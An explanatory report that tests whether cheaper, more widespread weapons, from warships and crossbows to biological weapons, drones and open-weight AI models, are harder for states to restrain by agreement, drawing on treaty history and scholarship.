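# Whether States Can Still Agree to Restrain a Capability as It Gets Cheaper

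## What it means for a capability to get cheaper and for states to restrain it

Arms control is agreement among states to limit the weapons they build, hold, sell or use. It predates the Cold War treaties that made the term familiar. In the Saint Petersburg Declaration of 1868, a group of states renounced explosive bullets, and in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five powers fixed the relative size of their fleets of large warships. Many of the best-known agreements since then concern nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, which few states have ever been able to build. Much of what worries governments in 2026 is far cheaper. A small drone costs a tiny fraction of the price of a combat aircraft, and a computer file costs almost nothing to copy, whether it holds malicious code or a trained AI model. The question is whether states can still agree to restrain a capability once it has become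 cheap and widespread.

Experts disagree about whether states can still agree to restrain a capability as it gets cheaper. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that diffuse weapons are harder to control because more states have to agree, and report that sceptics think AI is too diffuse for arms control. But they also count the modern bans on chemical and biological weapons, which have almost universal membership, among the most successful agreements. Some of the pessimism about AI has little to do with price. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and concludes that coordination on AI will be harder, chiefly because commercial and military competition push in the same direction and because AI has no close substitute. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate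 Military AI Risks* (2026) argues for negotiating anyway, but concedes that the openness this would require of military powers seems unattainable at present.

Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "cheap." It may mean that each weapon costs little, that an army can start using the weapon for little money, or that everybody already has it.

### Cheap to buy, cheap to field, widely held

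Unit cost is the price of one more item or copy, such as a rifle or a download. Entry cost is everything an actor must spend to field a capability usefully for the first time, including on the skill and organisation this requires. Diffusion is growth in the number of states and other actors that have the capability.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz bases his theory of how military innovations spread on a distinction of this kind, and applies it to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). In his theory, the speed of spread depends partly on money, meaning the unit cost of the hardware and whether it has a commercial market. It also depends on how far an armed force must change what it sees as its main job, and whether the change threatens its leaders. Horowitz's example is mid-nineteenth-century Europe. Mass production had turned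 the rifle from a craft weapon into a widely available one, and every country on the continent could get rifles, railways and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to work out how to combine them to move and concentrate force quickly, and the other armies then had to reorganise to catch up. Prussia stood out because it had learned to use equipment its neighbours could also buy, and that learning is part of the entry cost.

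Civilian demand can also spread an expensive capability. Railways were never cheap, but merchants wanted goods shipped fast, so dense rail networks spread around the world and armies benefited too.

Entry cost also depends on who is entering. Training a complex algorithm takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the finished algorithm runs on far less and, as Horowitz pointed out, can spread as easily as other software. Those who copy it therefore avoid the high cost of developing it. A claim that a capability "has become cheap" can be tested only if it specifies which cost fell and for whom.

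### What states can agree to, and why they do

A restraint agreement is any agreement, binding or not, by which states limit the making, holding, transfer or use of a capability. The most demanding kind is a possession ban, in which the parties agree not to make or hold the weapon. A use norm lets them own the weapon but limits how they may use it. For example, early in the twentieth century governments tried to confine submarines and bombing aircraft to certain targets, but abandoned those limits in wartime.

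Supply control acts at an earlier stage, with suppliers agreeing among themselves to limit exports of a weapon, its parts or its materials. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement dating from 1985, does this for the technologies behind chemical and biological weapons. Supply controls tend to divide states that have a weapon from states that must do without it. *The Foundations of Arms Control* (Daase and Kuhn 2025) treats this division as a lasting source of political dispute.

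Numerical limits let states keep a weapon but cap how many each may have. New START, between the United States and Russia, ran until February 2026 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed delivery vehicles and 800 launchers, including those in reserve. Many agreements combine different kinds of restraint. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, most members accept a ban on possession, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons but promise not to pass them on and to negotiate disarmament.

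Restraint does not require a treaty. Daase and Kuhn list the reasons a government may prefer an informal deal: it is quicker, avoids a fight over ratification at home, and is easier to leave. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status has had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War but have complied with the Australia Group's informal ones.

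The classic explanation of why rivals would agree to restraint is *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. According to Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, earlier writers accepted that enemies might share some interests but saw only conflict in military policy, and the book was new in finding a common interest there too. Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Schelling's article *The Future of Arms Control* lists the same aims but words the last in terms of "the costs and risks of preparation for war".

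Strategists never agreed on how important saving money was as an aim of arms control. *Arms Control and Cooperative Security* (Larsen and Wirtz, 2009) reports that most national security analysts put preventing war first. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center, a research institute, recalls that the strategist Herman Kahn accepted saving money as an aim but ranked it lower. Bernard Brodie, another strategist of that generation, considered it the strongest argument for arms control, because he thought war between the superpowers was already extremely unlikely and doubted that arms control could change the odds much. He saw a treaty that stopped both sides from buying expensive missile defences that did not work well as a prime example.

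Saving money can be a reason to restrain even a cheap weapon. The powers that signed the Washington Naval Treaty wanted above all to escape a ruinous race to build warships. A weapon with a low unit cost can also be a heavy expense if states buy it by the million, and the total cost includes the defences it forces on everyone else.

Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, sorts the motives differently from the 1961 list, into disarmament, stability and advantage. The last covers governments that negotiate to come out ahead. Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, points out that Schelling was recommending stability and nuclear coercion at almost the same time. In July 1961, Schelling advised President Kennedy in a memo to plan for nuclear strikes over Berlin as a form of bargaining. Gavin doubts that the Cold War record is as clean a model for new technologies as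 its admirers suppose. The three aims on the 1961 list remain a useful checklist of what states might hope to gain, but they were worked out for two nuclear superpowers and offer little guidance on a weapon that sixty governments and an unknown number of armed groups can buy.

Whatever an agreement's aim, each party wants to know whether the others are complying. Verification is how they check, using satellites, data exchanges and on-site inspections. Some agreements do without it. Daase and Kuhn explain that governments left formal verification out of the ban on biological weapons because nobody could watch every public and private laboratory capable of making them. Much of the difficulty there is that the technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. An inspector who finds a dual-use activity still has to decide what it is for, and the agreement may not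 settle the question if its drafters were vague about what they meant to permit.

### Reached and kept

States reach an agreement when the states that matter adopt it, meaning those that make the capability, use it, or could readily do so. They keep it when they in fact restrain their behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth quote the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who argues that a ban is hard to call a success if most of the world ratifies it but the weapon's producers and users reject it. A government with no use for a weapon gives up nothing by renouncing it, so a long list of signatures may reflect only how many states were indifferent. Most of the world's governments support the Mine Ban Treaty, but several major military powers have stayed outside it.

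An agreement of this sort counts here as partly reached, because the members that held the weapon gave it up but it does not cover the stocks and factories that matter most.

As a capability spreads, the number of states that matter grows. An agreement that includes every producer in one decade may include only half of them in the next, even if no state has cheated or withdrawn.

States can keep an agreement to varying degrees. Few agreements are never violated, and some hold for a period and then collapse when technology or politics changes. Scharre and Lamberth consider even partial or temporary restraint worthwhile if it reduces harm. States can also restrain themselves without a formal agreement, as Scharre and Lamberth say the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly did with anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs. Compliance counts as restraint only if a state forgoes something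 it would otherwise have done. Because the parties are states, use by an armed group does not by itself break the agreement, though it may destroy much of the benefit the parties hoped for.

### Two versions of the cost rule

This report tests the cost rule: the cheaper and more widespread a capability is, the less likely states are to reach or keep an agreement to restrain it. People who assert this rule may mean either of two things, and evidence about one can be irrelevant to the other.

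According to the level version, states restrain expensive weapons more often, and for longer, than cheap ones. The trend version is that an agreement to restrain a given weapon weakens as that weapon's price falls, whatever the starting price. A weapon that has been cheap since its invention can be used to test the level version but not the trend version. If a weapon's price has fallen by nine-tenths but is still high, the trend version predicts that the agreement will weaken, while the level version does not.

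*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this trend for AI. In its example, a leading country and a following country both pause development of the most advanced AI, but the world's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that cheats could reach the frozen frontier sooner with each month that passes. The follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause and 5.74 months after two years. The shorter that time, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating. When it falls to about 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause, monitoring costs as much as cooperation is worth, even though neither country's intentions have changed. Gan presents the figures as illustrations drawn from a scenario, and they depend heavily on the assumptions. If monitoring costs half as much, the pause lasts to month 31.8, and if it costs twice as much, the pause is not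 viable even at the outset. The model tracks the time a country needs to break out of the agreement rather than the price of doing so, but the two are closely related, since cheaper inputs are one reason things take less time.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes another way a limit can weaken. If states cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, progress can still continue because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computation. A limit on one input therefore loses force as the other inputs improve. Finke also looked at the closing provisions of earlier agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement on climate. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave, and none gave specific conditions under which the whole agreement would lapse. So a government that believes falling costs have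 made a treaty worthless may find that the treaty lets it leave but provides no way to adjust the terms.

Strong evidence against the level version would be cheap, widely held weapons that the relevant states have renounced and do not use, together with expensive weapons that states tried and failed to restrain. For example, expanding bullets are cheap, and many states have renounced their use in war since 1899, whereas the rules on submarines and bombers broke down. But one such pair settles little, because the rule is about likelihood and allows exceptions. These weapons also differ in more than price. Giving up expanding bullets cost armies far less military advantage than giving up submarines or bombers would have, and military value and ease of verification may explain the difference that the rule attributes to cost.

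An agreement that held, or gained members, while the price of the weapon dropped steeply would be evidence against the trend version. An agreement that collapsed while the price stayed the same would be weaker evidence, since it would show only that something else can also bring agreements down. Timing matters, because a fall in price that came after the collapse cannot have caused it. The kind of cost also matters. If an agreement held while unit cost fell but entry cost stayed high, a defender of the rule can fairly reply that the capability never became cheap in the relevant sense.

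Diffusion brings a harder problem, because an agreement may itself limit how many states acquire a capability. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, and Daase and Kuhn give much of the credit to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If they are right, few states have nuclear weapons partly because an agreement worked, so the case doesn't prove that scarce weapons are easier to restrain.

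Six cases test the rule: chemical weapons, landmines, small arms, drones, cyber tools, and open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Three positions lead to different predictions about these cases. The first is that states cannot restrain what is cheap. The second is that cheapness gives powerful states a reason to agree, because a cheap weapon helps the weak against them. The third is that cost matters less than other properties of the weapon.

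## The argument that cheap capabilities cannot be restrained

Five arguments support the claim that states cannot restrain cheap capabilities. As a capability gets cheaper, more states can afford it, so more of them have to agree. Small-scale production is easier to hide. Armed groups that sign no treaties can get the weapon. Supply controls become less effective as more sellers enter the market and designs become available as computer files. Governments also save little money by giving up something cheap.

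People who make these arguments seldom claim that restraint is impossible. Lamberth and Scharre put the case most plainly in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, a follow-up to their 2022 paper: "The more diffuse a weapon, the harder it will be to control". They are firmest about supply control, and think a regime designed to "bottle up" AI would probably fail. They still call arms control for AI "difficult but not impossible in all circumstances". The claim that restraint gets harder is easier to defend than the claim that it becomes impossible, and the evidence for each of the five arguments bears mostly on the first claim.

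### More states have to agree

For much of Cold War arms control, only the two superpowers had to agree on terms, and other countries could then follow. As a capability gets cheaper, more governments have to agree, and each additional one may refuse to sign, or may sign and cheat.

If each capable state complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all *n* comply is 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.90 for 2 states, 0.63 for 9 and 0.08 for 50. For all 50 to comply with probability 0.90, each would have to comply with probability 0.998. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the 0.95 and real treaties do not meet the calculation's assumptions.

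States do not decide independently, which makes both full compliance and total collapse more likely than the multiplication suggests. In a study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, the political scientist James Morrow found that a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Governments also follow leaders. In the extreme case where fifty states all copy one leader, the probability that everyone complies is 0.95, the same as for a single state. The probability that all fifty break the agreement together is then 0.05, whereas this would practically never happen if they chose separately.

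The calculation also counts a single violation as failure. If fifty states each comply independently with probability 0.95, the expected number of violators is two or three, and the probability of five or fewer is 0.96. An agreement that can tolerate five violators is therefore likely to hold, while one that requires full compliance is very likely to fail. Many agreements can tolerate a few violators. The Non-Proliferation Treaty still restrains most states, even though four states outside it hold nuclear weapons. How many violators an agreement can tolerate depends on who they are, what the weapon lets them do, and whether other states follow their example.

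The 0.95 figure is also not equally plausible for every state. A government gives up nothing by renouncing a weapon it has no use for, so the calculation should count only states with both the means and a motive. A lower price gives more states the means but may not give more of them a motive. The result also depends on the period the figure covers. If 0.95 is the chance that a state complies for one year, two states have only a 0.36 chance of both complying for ten years, yet the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) lasted thirty. Agreement does get harder as the number of states grows, but much more slowly than simple multiplication implies.

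### Small production is easier to hide

The battleship is the standard example of a weapon that nobody could conceal. Hors d'Oeuvres of Battle's *Arms Control is Getting Harder*, a post on a military affairs blog, calls battleships "effectively impossible to hide" and adds that an observer could estimate a ship's power from its dimensions and guns. (The post attributes the growing difficulty of arms control to the complexity of modern weapons and does not mention their price.) A workshop that makes small weapons may look like any other workshop, and closing it during an inspection costs its owner little.

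Scharre and Lamberth argue that the parties may need a formal inspection system for weapons that states can build in secret, whereas their own observation may be enough for visible ones. They quote the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who point out that the openness that reassures a rival about compliance can also show the rival where to attack. The less of a weapon that can be seen from outside, the more access inspectors need and the more the host exposes. Software is especially hard to inspect because a state could install a forbidden version after the inspectors had left.

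When a limit on the thing that worries them would be hard to check, governments have sometimes limited something more visible instead. Several Cold War treaties limited or banned whole classes of missile, including conventionally armed ones, because a ban on nuclear-armed missiles alone would have been harder to check. The parties gave up more than they needed to in exchange for a rule that each could monitor. This works only if the weapon has some large, stable outward feature, and many small weapons have none.

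But concealment does not follow price very closely. Scharre and Lamberth's own examples of weapons that states can develop secretly are chemical and nuclear weapons, and a nuclear programme is among the most expensive a government can undertake. States could even hide the size of large warships, which were easy to count but hard to weigh. Italy built cruisers of more than 11,000 tons under a 10,000-ton limit. A cheap process, meanwhile, can require large equipment, leave obvious traces and resemble little legitimate activity, all of which make it harder to hide.

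### Some users sign nothing

Legion Magazine, published for Canadian veterans, makes the third argument, which is that terrorist organisations such as al-Qaida and what it calls rogue states such as Iran and North Korea operate outside international conventions and make control and verification "difficult if not impossible". As the cost of acquiring a weapon falls, more such groups can field it.

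Lamberth and Scharre consider fear of retaliation in kind the main reason states keep their promises in war. This reciprocity breaks down with an armed group, which has promised nothing and would not lose any benefit of a government's restraint by using the weapon itself. A government facing such a group may conclude that it gets nothing in return for its own restraint.

When armed groups can get a cheap weapon, an agreement among states to restrain it brings less benefit, but the states can still have reasons to keep it. A government that keeps its promise to other governments still gets their restraint in exchange. It may also not need the same weapon to fight the group, since it has better ones that the group cannot afford. And many armed groups get their arms from state arsenals or from dealers whom states license, so an agreement that empties the arsenals can reduce what reaches the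 groups. The argument that cheap weapons cannot be restrained is strongest where a group can make the weapon itself from civilian goods and where the best defence is to own the same weapon.

### Supply controls leak

*An Economic Strategy to Control Arms Proliferation*, a late-1990s article in Issues in Science and Technology, explains why even a small group of sellers finds it hard to refuse the same customers. Developing an advanced fighter or radar takes a huge fixed investment, but each additional unit costs much less, so producers want long production runs. When the Cold War ended, American spending on major weapons fell by about 40 per cent from its 1980s peak and allied spending fell further, so manufacturers looked abroad to replace the lost orders. American companies told the Pentagon that if they did not sell to a doubtful customer, the Europeans would.

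A seller's interest can also differ from its country's. In the article's example, a firm charges $800 million to license technology that cost American taxpayers $4 billion to develop, because it expects to lose less than $800 million to the new competitor. Other American firms may lose more, but the seller does not count their losses. The article proposes, as an experiment worth trying, that the few countries able to build the most advanced systems agree to restrain exports and perhaps share industrial work in return.

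Competition among sellers is enough to make supply controls leak, even for weapons as expensive as these. Lower entry costs make the problem worse by adding sellers. Three or four governments might agree to refuse a customer, but once a dozen countries can make an adequate version, those that refuse mostly just lose a sale.

Digital designs also weaken export controls, which rely on governments agreeing on a list of sensitive items, exporters applying for licences, and customs officers being able to stop shipments. Governments have adapted such lists before. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear-related exports, issued a list of dual-use goods in 1992, and more than 40 states now take part in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. But new technologies now appear faster than members can agree to list them, and a design file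 can cross a border without passing a customs officer. A state can also hold a design in reserve, which leaves others little to detect until it starts production.

Leaks undermine controls on files more than controls on goods. Lamberth and Scharre argue that controls on advanced AI chips can work even if some chips are smuggled, because a developer needs thousands of them to train a leading model. A single leaked copy of a file, however, is as good as the original and can supply everybody. Meta tried to restrict access to its language model LLaMA, but someone posted it on the message board 4chan. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that chip controls may have to be combined with controls on trained models.

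However, a design file is not always a usable weapon. Someone who downloads the design of a missile part avoids the cost of designing it, but still needs the machine to make it, suitable metal, and people who can assemble and test the result. Export controls on machines and materials therefore remain partly effective, and even scholarship that calls the new conditions nearly unmanageable recommends keeping the existing control systems and adding other measures.

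### Giving up a cheap weapon saves little

States may restrain a capability to save money, and a falling price can remove that motive directly. The classic case of that motive is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which covered capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), the most expensive weapons of their day. Japan had adopted an "eight-eight" plan for eight of each type, none more than eight years old. According to Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, Japan's naval budget rose nearly fivefold between 1917 and 1921, while the United States set out to build a "Navy Second to None". O'Neil (2003), in *Interwar U.S. and Japanese National Product and Defense Expenditure*, estimates that by 1921 Japan was spending 314 million yen a year on naval equipment and aircraft, a third of its defence budget.

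A global downturn made the naval race look unaffordable or at least foolish. The war had drained Britain. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) reports that the United States could have outbuilt everyone, but that Americans from pacifists to ultranationalists regarded the expense as waste. Japan's navy minister Katō Tomosaburō, who had designed the eight-eight plan, admitted, "There was no chance of building an eight-eight fleet." He wanted an opportunity to drop the plan, and the American invitation to a conference gave him one.

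Five powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. The treaty, printed in the State Department's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons, and with a few exceptions nobody could start one for ten years. The parties agreed to scrap surplus ships, including some still under construction. Japan had insisted on 70 per cent of the American tonnage but accepted 60 after senior naval officers in Tokyo advised that a failed conference would start a shipbuilding race Japan could not win.

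The treaty had no verification clause. Each party told the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel, and what the ship's main dimensions were, but no inspector checked these reports. Scharre and Lamberth suggest that the drafters may have expected navies to observe construction for themselves. Navies would have had time to do so, because a party could replace a ship twenty years after its completion and lay the new keel after seventeen, which implies about three years of visible construction.

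By 1924 Japan's spending on naval equipment and aircraft had fallen by 58 per cent, to 132 million yen, and its total defence spending had fallen from 924 million to 579 million. The treaty did not cause all of this decline. Warshipsresearch's *Japanese preliminary defence budget* (2022), a blog post drawing on Dutch naval records, reports that Tokyo had already cut its navy estimate in November 1921, the month the conference opened. Costlow, a critic of arms control, argues that the treaty mostly confirmed spending cuts the governments had already chosen. American defence spending halved between 1921 and 1922, but it had also almost halved the year before, as the country demobilised. Some of the competition also moved to cruisers. The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and Japan designed heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

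On 29 December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State* gives the aim as "discontinuance of the ratio system", under which Japan had accepted inferior tonnage in 1922. Secretary of State Cordell Hull, in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State* (1934), expressed regret but acknowledged that any nation had the right not to renew. The treaty expired at the end of 1936. *Disarmament in Perspective* attributes the failure to Japanese leaders who had come to value empire above economy. A fall in the price of warships cannot explain it. O'Neil's figures imply that naval equipment became cheaper in Japan during the Depression but by 1934 cost about 6 per cent more than in 1921. By then Japan's spending on it had more than doubled in three years.

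The treaty supports part of the savings argument. Expense led rivals to negotiate, as it did in other naval cases, including the 1930 agreement between Greece and Turkey. But because all these cases concern warships, they show only that states will restrain a costly weapon to save money, not that they refuse to restrain cheap ones. *Disarmament in Perspective* also describes agreements from the same years that demilitarised the Arctic islands of Spitsbergen and parts of the border between Finland and Soviet Russia, mainly to settle territorial disputes. States with reasons like these may agree to restraint even when it saves little money.

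### What depends on cost and what does not

Only the savings argument depends on cost throughout, and the cost that matters is a state's total spending on the weapon. Unit cost matters directly when a capability is a file, because copying is so cheap that one leak can defeat a control. For other capabilities, supply controls weaken because more sellers compete. The difficulty of getting many states to agree and the problem of armed groups both come from diffusion, which does not require a fall in price. Railways spread while they were expensive, and allies can give weapons away.

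How easily a state can hide a weapon depends on the weapon's size and on how closely the work resembles civilian work. A cheap weapon that leaves obvious traces may be easier to monitor than an expensive one that a state can develop in secret. To show that price itself matters, a defender of the cost rule therefore needs cases in which agreements weakened as the weapon got cheaper, even though no more states had it and it was no easier to hide.

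## The argument that cheap weapons give powerful states a reason to agree

A low price can also make states more willing to agree. Rich states are strong partly because they can buy weapons that others cannot, and a cheap, powerful weapon takes that advantage away. If so, the strongest governments should want a ban most when everyone can afford the weapon, which is when the cost rule predicts that bans will fail.

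### A budget of 100 against a budget of 5

Suppose a rich state can spend 100 on arms, its rival can spend 5, and either needs only two of a new weapon to destroy the other's main cities. While the weapon costs 20, the rich state can buy five and the rival none, so the rich state has no reason to give it up. Once the price falls to 1, the rich state can buy 100 and the rival five. The rich state still has twenty times as many, but each can now destroy the other. The rich state gains a reason to give up the weapon when the price reaches 2.5, because the rival can then afford two.

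A ban would restore most of the rich state's lead, since the two states would again compete with ordinary forces bought from budgets of 100 and 5. How much the rich state loses by the ban depends on what else it owns. If it already has another weapon that does the same job, it loses almost nothing.

The example works only for a weapon so destructive that a few are enough. With rifles, 100 against five would still be a large advantage, and the rich state might welcome the lower price. The example also does not explain why the rival would sign, since the weapon is its one chance of matching the rich state. The rival might fear neighbours who also have 5 to spend, or doubt that it would survive the rich state's retaliation.

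The rich state can also try to stop the price from falling by declining to do the research, which it can do without any other state's agreement. Copying is so much cheaper than developing that a poor state may never get the weapon unless a rich one develops it first.

### Crossbows and early guns

Rulers had a motive of this kind long before the twentieth century. A medieval knight's horse, armour and training were expensive, and a soldier with little training could kill him with a crossbow. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of the Western Church, forbade crossbowmen and archers to use their skill against Christians, on pain of excommunication. The ruling does not mention cost, and because it also covers archers, protecting knights was at most part of its purpose.

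Princes ignored the ban. Richard I of England employed crossbowmen and died in 1199 from a crossbow wound. The Church had imposed the ban without bargaining with rulers, and could threaten offenders only with spiritual penalties. The ban also let armies use crossbows against non-Christians, so workshops had no reason to stop making them. A prince who gave up crossbows would have had no better weapon to replace them, and would have been weaker against a neighbour who kept them, especially in a siege.

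Early limits on guns met the same difficulty. An English law of 1541 reserved handguns and crossbows for people with at least £100 a year from land. Henry VIII wanted commoners to keep practising with the longbow, and he wanted fewer armed robbers. In 1544, at war with France, he suspended the limit because he needed men who could shoot. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns had more success. From the early seventeenth century, they confined gun-making to licensed smiths and controlled it for more than two centuries. But they ruled the whole country and faced no foreign army, so they did not need a rival's agreement. The colonial powers did not need one either when they limited gun sales to Africa.

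### Meselson's visit to Fort Detrick

The best-known modern version of the argument comes from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who worked on chemical and biological weapons as a consultant to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the summer of 1963. In Statecraft's interview *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, given when he was 94, he recalled touring Fort Detrick, the Army's biological warfare centre in Maryland, and noticing a building about seven storeys high with fake windows. The colonel showing him round said it held a 10,000-gallon reactor for making anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why the Army wanted them, the colonel said they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

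Meselson thought this was the best possible reason to stop. The United States could afford nuclear weapons and most countries could not, so a "super cheap strategic weapon" would mainly help everybody else. He reasoned that the United States should want strategic weapons to be so expensive that no other country, or at least none but its allies, could buy them. He asked the interviewer to imagine hydrogen bombs that cost a dollar each.

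For several years the argument had no effect. The agency's director suggested that the president's national security staff take up the subject, but they replied that they were too busy. Cabinet-level officials became interested only when West Germany's defence minister asked for authority to use the American chemical weapons stored in that country. After the 1968 election, Richard Nixon chose Henry Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as national security adviser. Kissinger ran into Meselson at Boston airport and asked him what he should do about chemical and biological weapons. Meselson offered to write him some papers.

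Meselson's recollections, recorded six decades later, may make his argument sound neater than it was, but he made much the same case at the time. On 30 April 1969 he testified at a closed hearing of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which published the hearing that June as *Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1969). In his written statement, he warned that chemical and biological weapons, once developed, could be "exceedingly cheap" and would spread quickly. He expected the great powers to lead the way unless they deliberately held back. He told the senators that these powers would have little use for the weapons, but that poor countries without nuclear arms might find them attractive.

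Meselson was more cautious about cost in 1969 than in the interview. When Senator Stuart Symington suggested that any angry country could prepare a biological attack in a single room, Meselson disagreed. Even Switzerland or Israel, he said, would need a large research and testing effort to make a biological weapon that worked reliably. In other words, the weapons were cheap to produce but expensive to develop, and the great powers could lower the development cost for everyone by doing the research first.

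### How cheap were biological weapons?

Two months after the hearing, fourteen experts, each from a different country, gave UN Secretary-General U Thant a study of the same weapons, the United Nations' *Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons and the Effects of Their Possible Use* (1969). In the foreword, U Thant repeated his earlier warning that almost any country could make such weapons cheaply, quickly and in secret, and that this made inspection much harder.

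The experts themselves were less sure that the weapons were cheap. They estimated that a plant complex that could fill munitions with up to 10,000 tons of the nerve agent sarin a year would cost about $150 million, before operating expenses. An army could never rely on such weapons alone, so it would have to pay for them on top of its conventional arms. A squadron of modern bombers would cost far more than the bombs it carried. The experts expected a sophisticated arsenal to be very expensive, but thought that any developing country could somehow acquire a limited one.

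*Horrors Beyond Control Of Mankind*, a New Zealand Press Association news report of July 1969, reports estimates of the cost of developing different weapons. A programme to produce a one-megaton nuclear weapon would cost $5 billion to $10 billion over several years, and a programme to produce 15 tons of nerve agent or 10 tons of biological agent would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. By these estimates, a biological programme could cost anywhere from a tenth as much as a nuclear one to just as much.

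Writers on biological weapons often repeat a much more dramatic comparison, in which attacking civilians costs about $2,000 per square kilometre with conventional weapons, $800 with nuclear weapons, $600 with nerve gas and $1 with biological weapons. They usually credit it to experts who advised the United Nations in 1969. The study's sections on production and delivery contain no price per square kilometre, so the figures should not be treated as its finding.

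The $1 figure also cannot include the cost of developing the weapon. If a biological programme cost $1 billion, the bottom of the experts' range, it would have to cover a billion square kilometres, nearly seven times the Earth's land area, to bring the average down to $1. At most, the figure is the cost of agent per square kilometre for a state that already has a working weapon and aircraft to deliver it. Meselson's argument depends only on copying the weapon being much cheaper than building nuclear bombs, and the 1969 estimates are consistent with that.

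### Why Nixon gave them up

The Meselson CBW Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969*, a Harvard collection of documents, dates the order for a government-wide policy review to 28 May 1969 and Nixon's decision to 25 November. Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether and limited research on them to defence. He kept the chemical weapons stockpile for retaliation but ruled out being the first to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals.

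US officials had reasons to keep the chemical stockpile. In *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents*, a declassified report completed on 10 November 1969, they judged that Soviet leaders controlled chemical weapons as tightly as nuclear ones. They expected the Soviets to use chemical weapons in a general nuclear war if Moscow saw an advantage, but believed the Soviets would not start chemical warfare in a conventional war against an opponent able to reply in kind.

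The difference between the two decisions counts against cheapness as the main explanation. Meselson had told the Senate hearing that nerve gas was the easier weapon for small states. He thought a considerable number of them could equip their artillery and air forces with it without great economic strain, whereas biological weapons would require a costly programme. If fear of cheap weapons spreading to many states had driven the policy, Nixon should have given up nerve gas first.

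Doubts about military value explain the difference better. Meselson recalled in the interview that Fort Detrick had great trouble persuading any of the armed services to want a biological weapon. Commanders needed to know how many aircraft to send, and for most diseases nobody knew how large a dose would infect a person. He told the senators that a biological bomb might kill people over thousands of square miles or might kill nobody. Even a successful attack would take days to produce casualties, so biological weapons were poorly suited to the battlefield.

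American nuclear weapons gave Nixon another reason to renounce biological weapons. Meselson called a biological attack on a nuclear power "absolutely lunatic" because it would leave the victim's missiles ready to fire. Nixon seems to have agreed. His speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." This supports Meselson's point about cost, because biological weapons would help weaker states only if the United States already had something better. Unlike a medieval prince giving up crossbows, Nixon could renounce germs without becoming weaker than a rival who kept them.

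Public opinion also mattered. In March 1968 nerve agent from an Army test in Utah had apparently killed about 6,000 sheep, and critics in Congress were attacking the use of tear gas in Vietnam. The clearest evidence of political pressure comes from the debate over toxins, the poisons that living things produce, which the November decision had left unsettled. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using them, and the State Department wanted to give them up. Kissinger proposed banning toxins from organisms and allowing synthetic ones. In a paper against keeping any toxins, Meselson quoted a Washington Post editorial's question of how a president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism. Kissinger later told him that only the section on the president's credibility had mattered to Nixon, who renounced all toxins in February 1970.

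Cheapness therefore looks like a supporting reason. Nixon's public explanation of the November decision cited uncontrollable effects such as global epidemics and did not mention price. Yet the editors of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who printed Meselson's testimony as *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* in January 1970, considered it an important contribution to the review. Meselson's argument gave Washington a reason to care whether poorer countries stopped making the weapons, whereas doubtful military value could explain only why the United States stopped.

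### A ban without inspection

Britain had already proposed a treaty in a working paper of August 1968, which the Senate committee reprinted with Meselson's testimony. The paper suggested dealing with biological weapons on their own because governments were not ready to give up chemical ones, which a separate treaty banned in the 1990s. The British conceded that nobody could verify a biological ban in the usual sense, since a state could grow the organisms quickly and cheaply even in a makeshift laboratory. They saw the choice as a treaty without verification or no treaty.

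The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans its members from developing, making or possessing biological agents or toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification. Britain had also suggested that a body of experts investigate complaints. The final text instead lets a member complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto any action.

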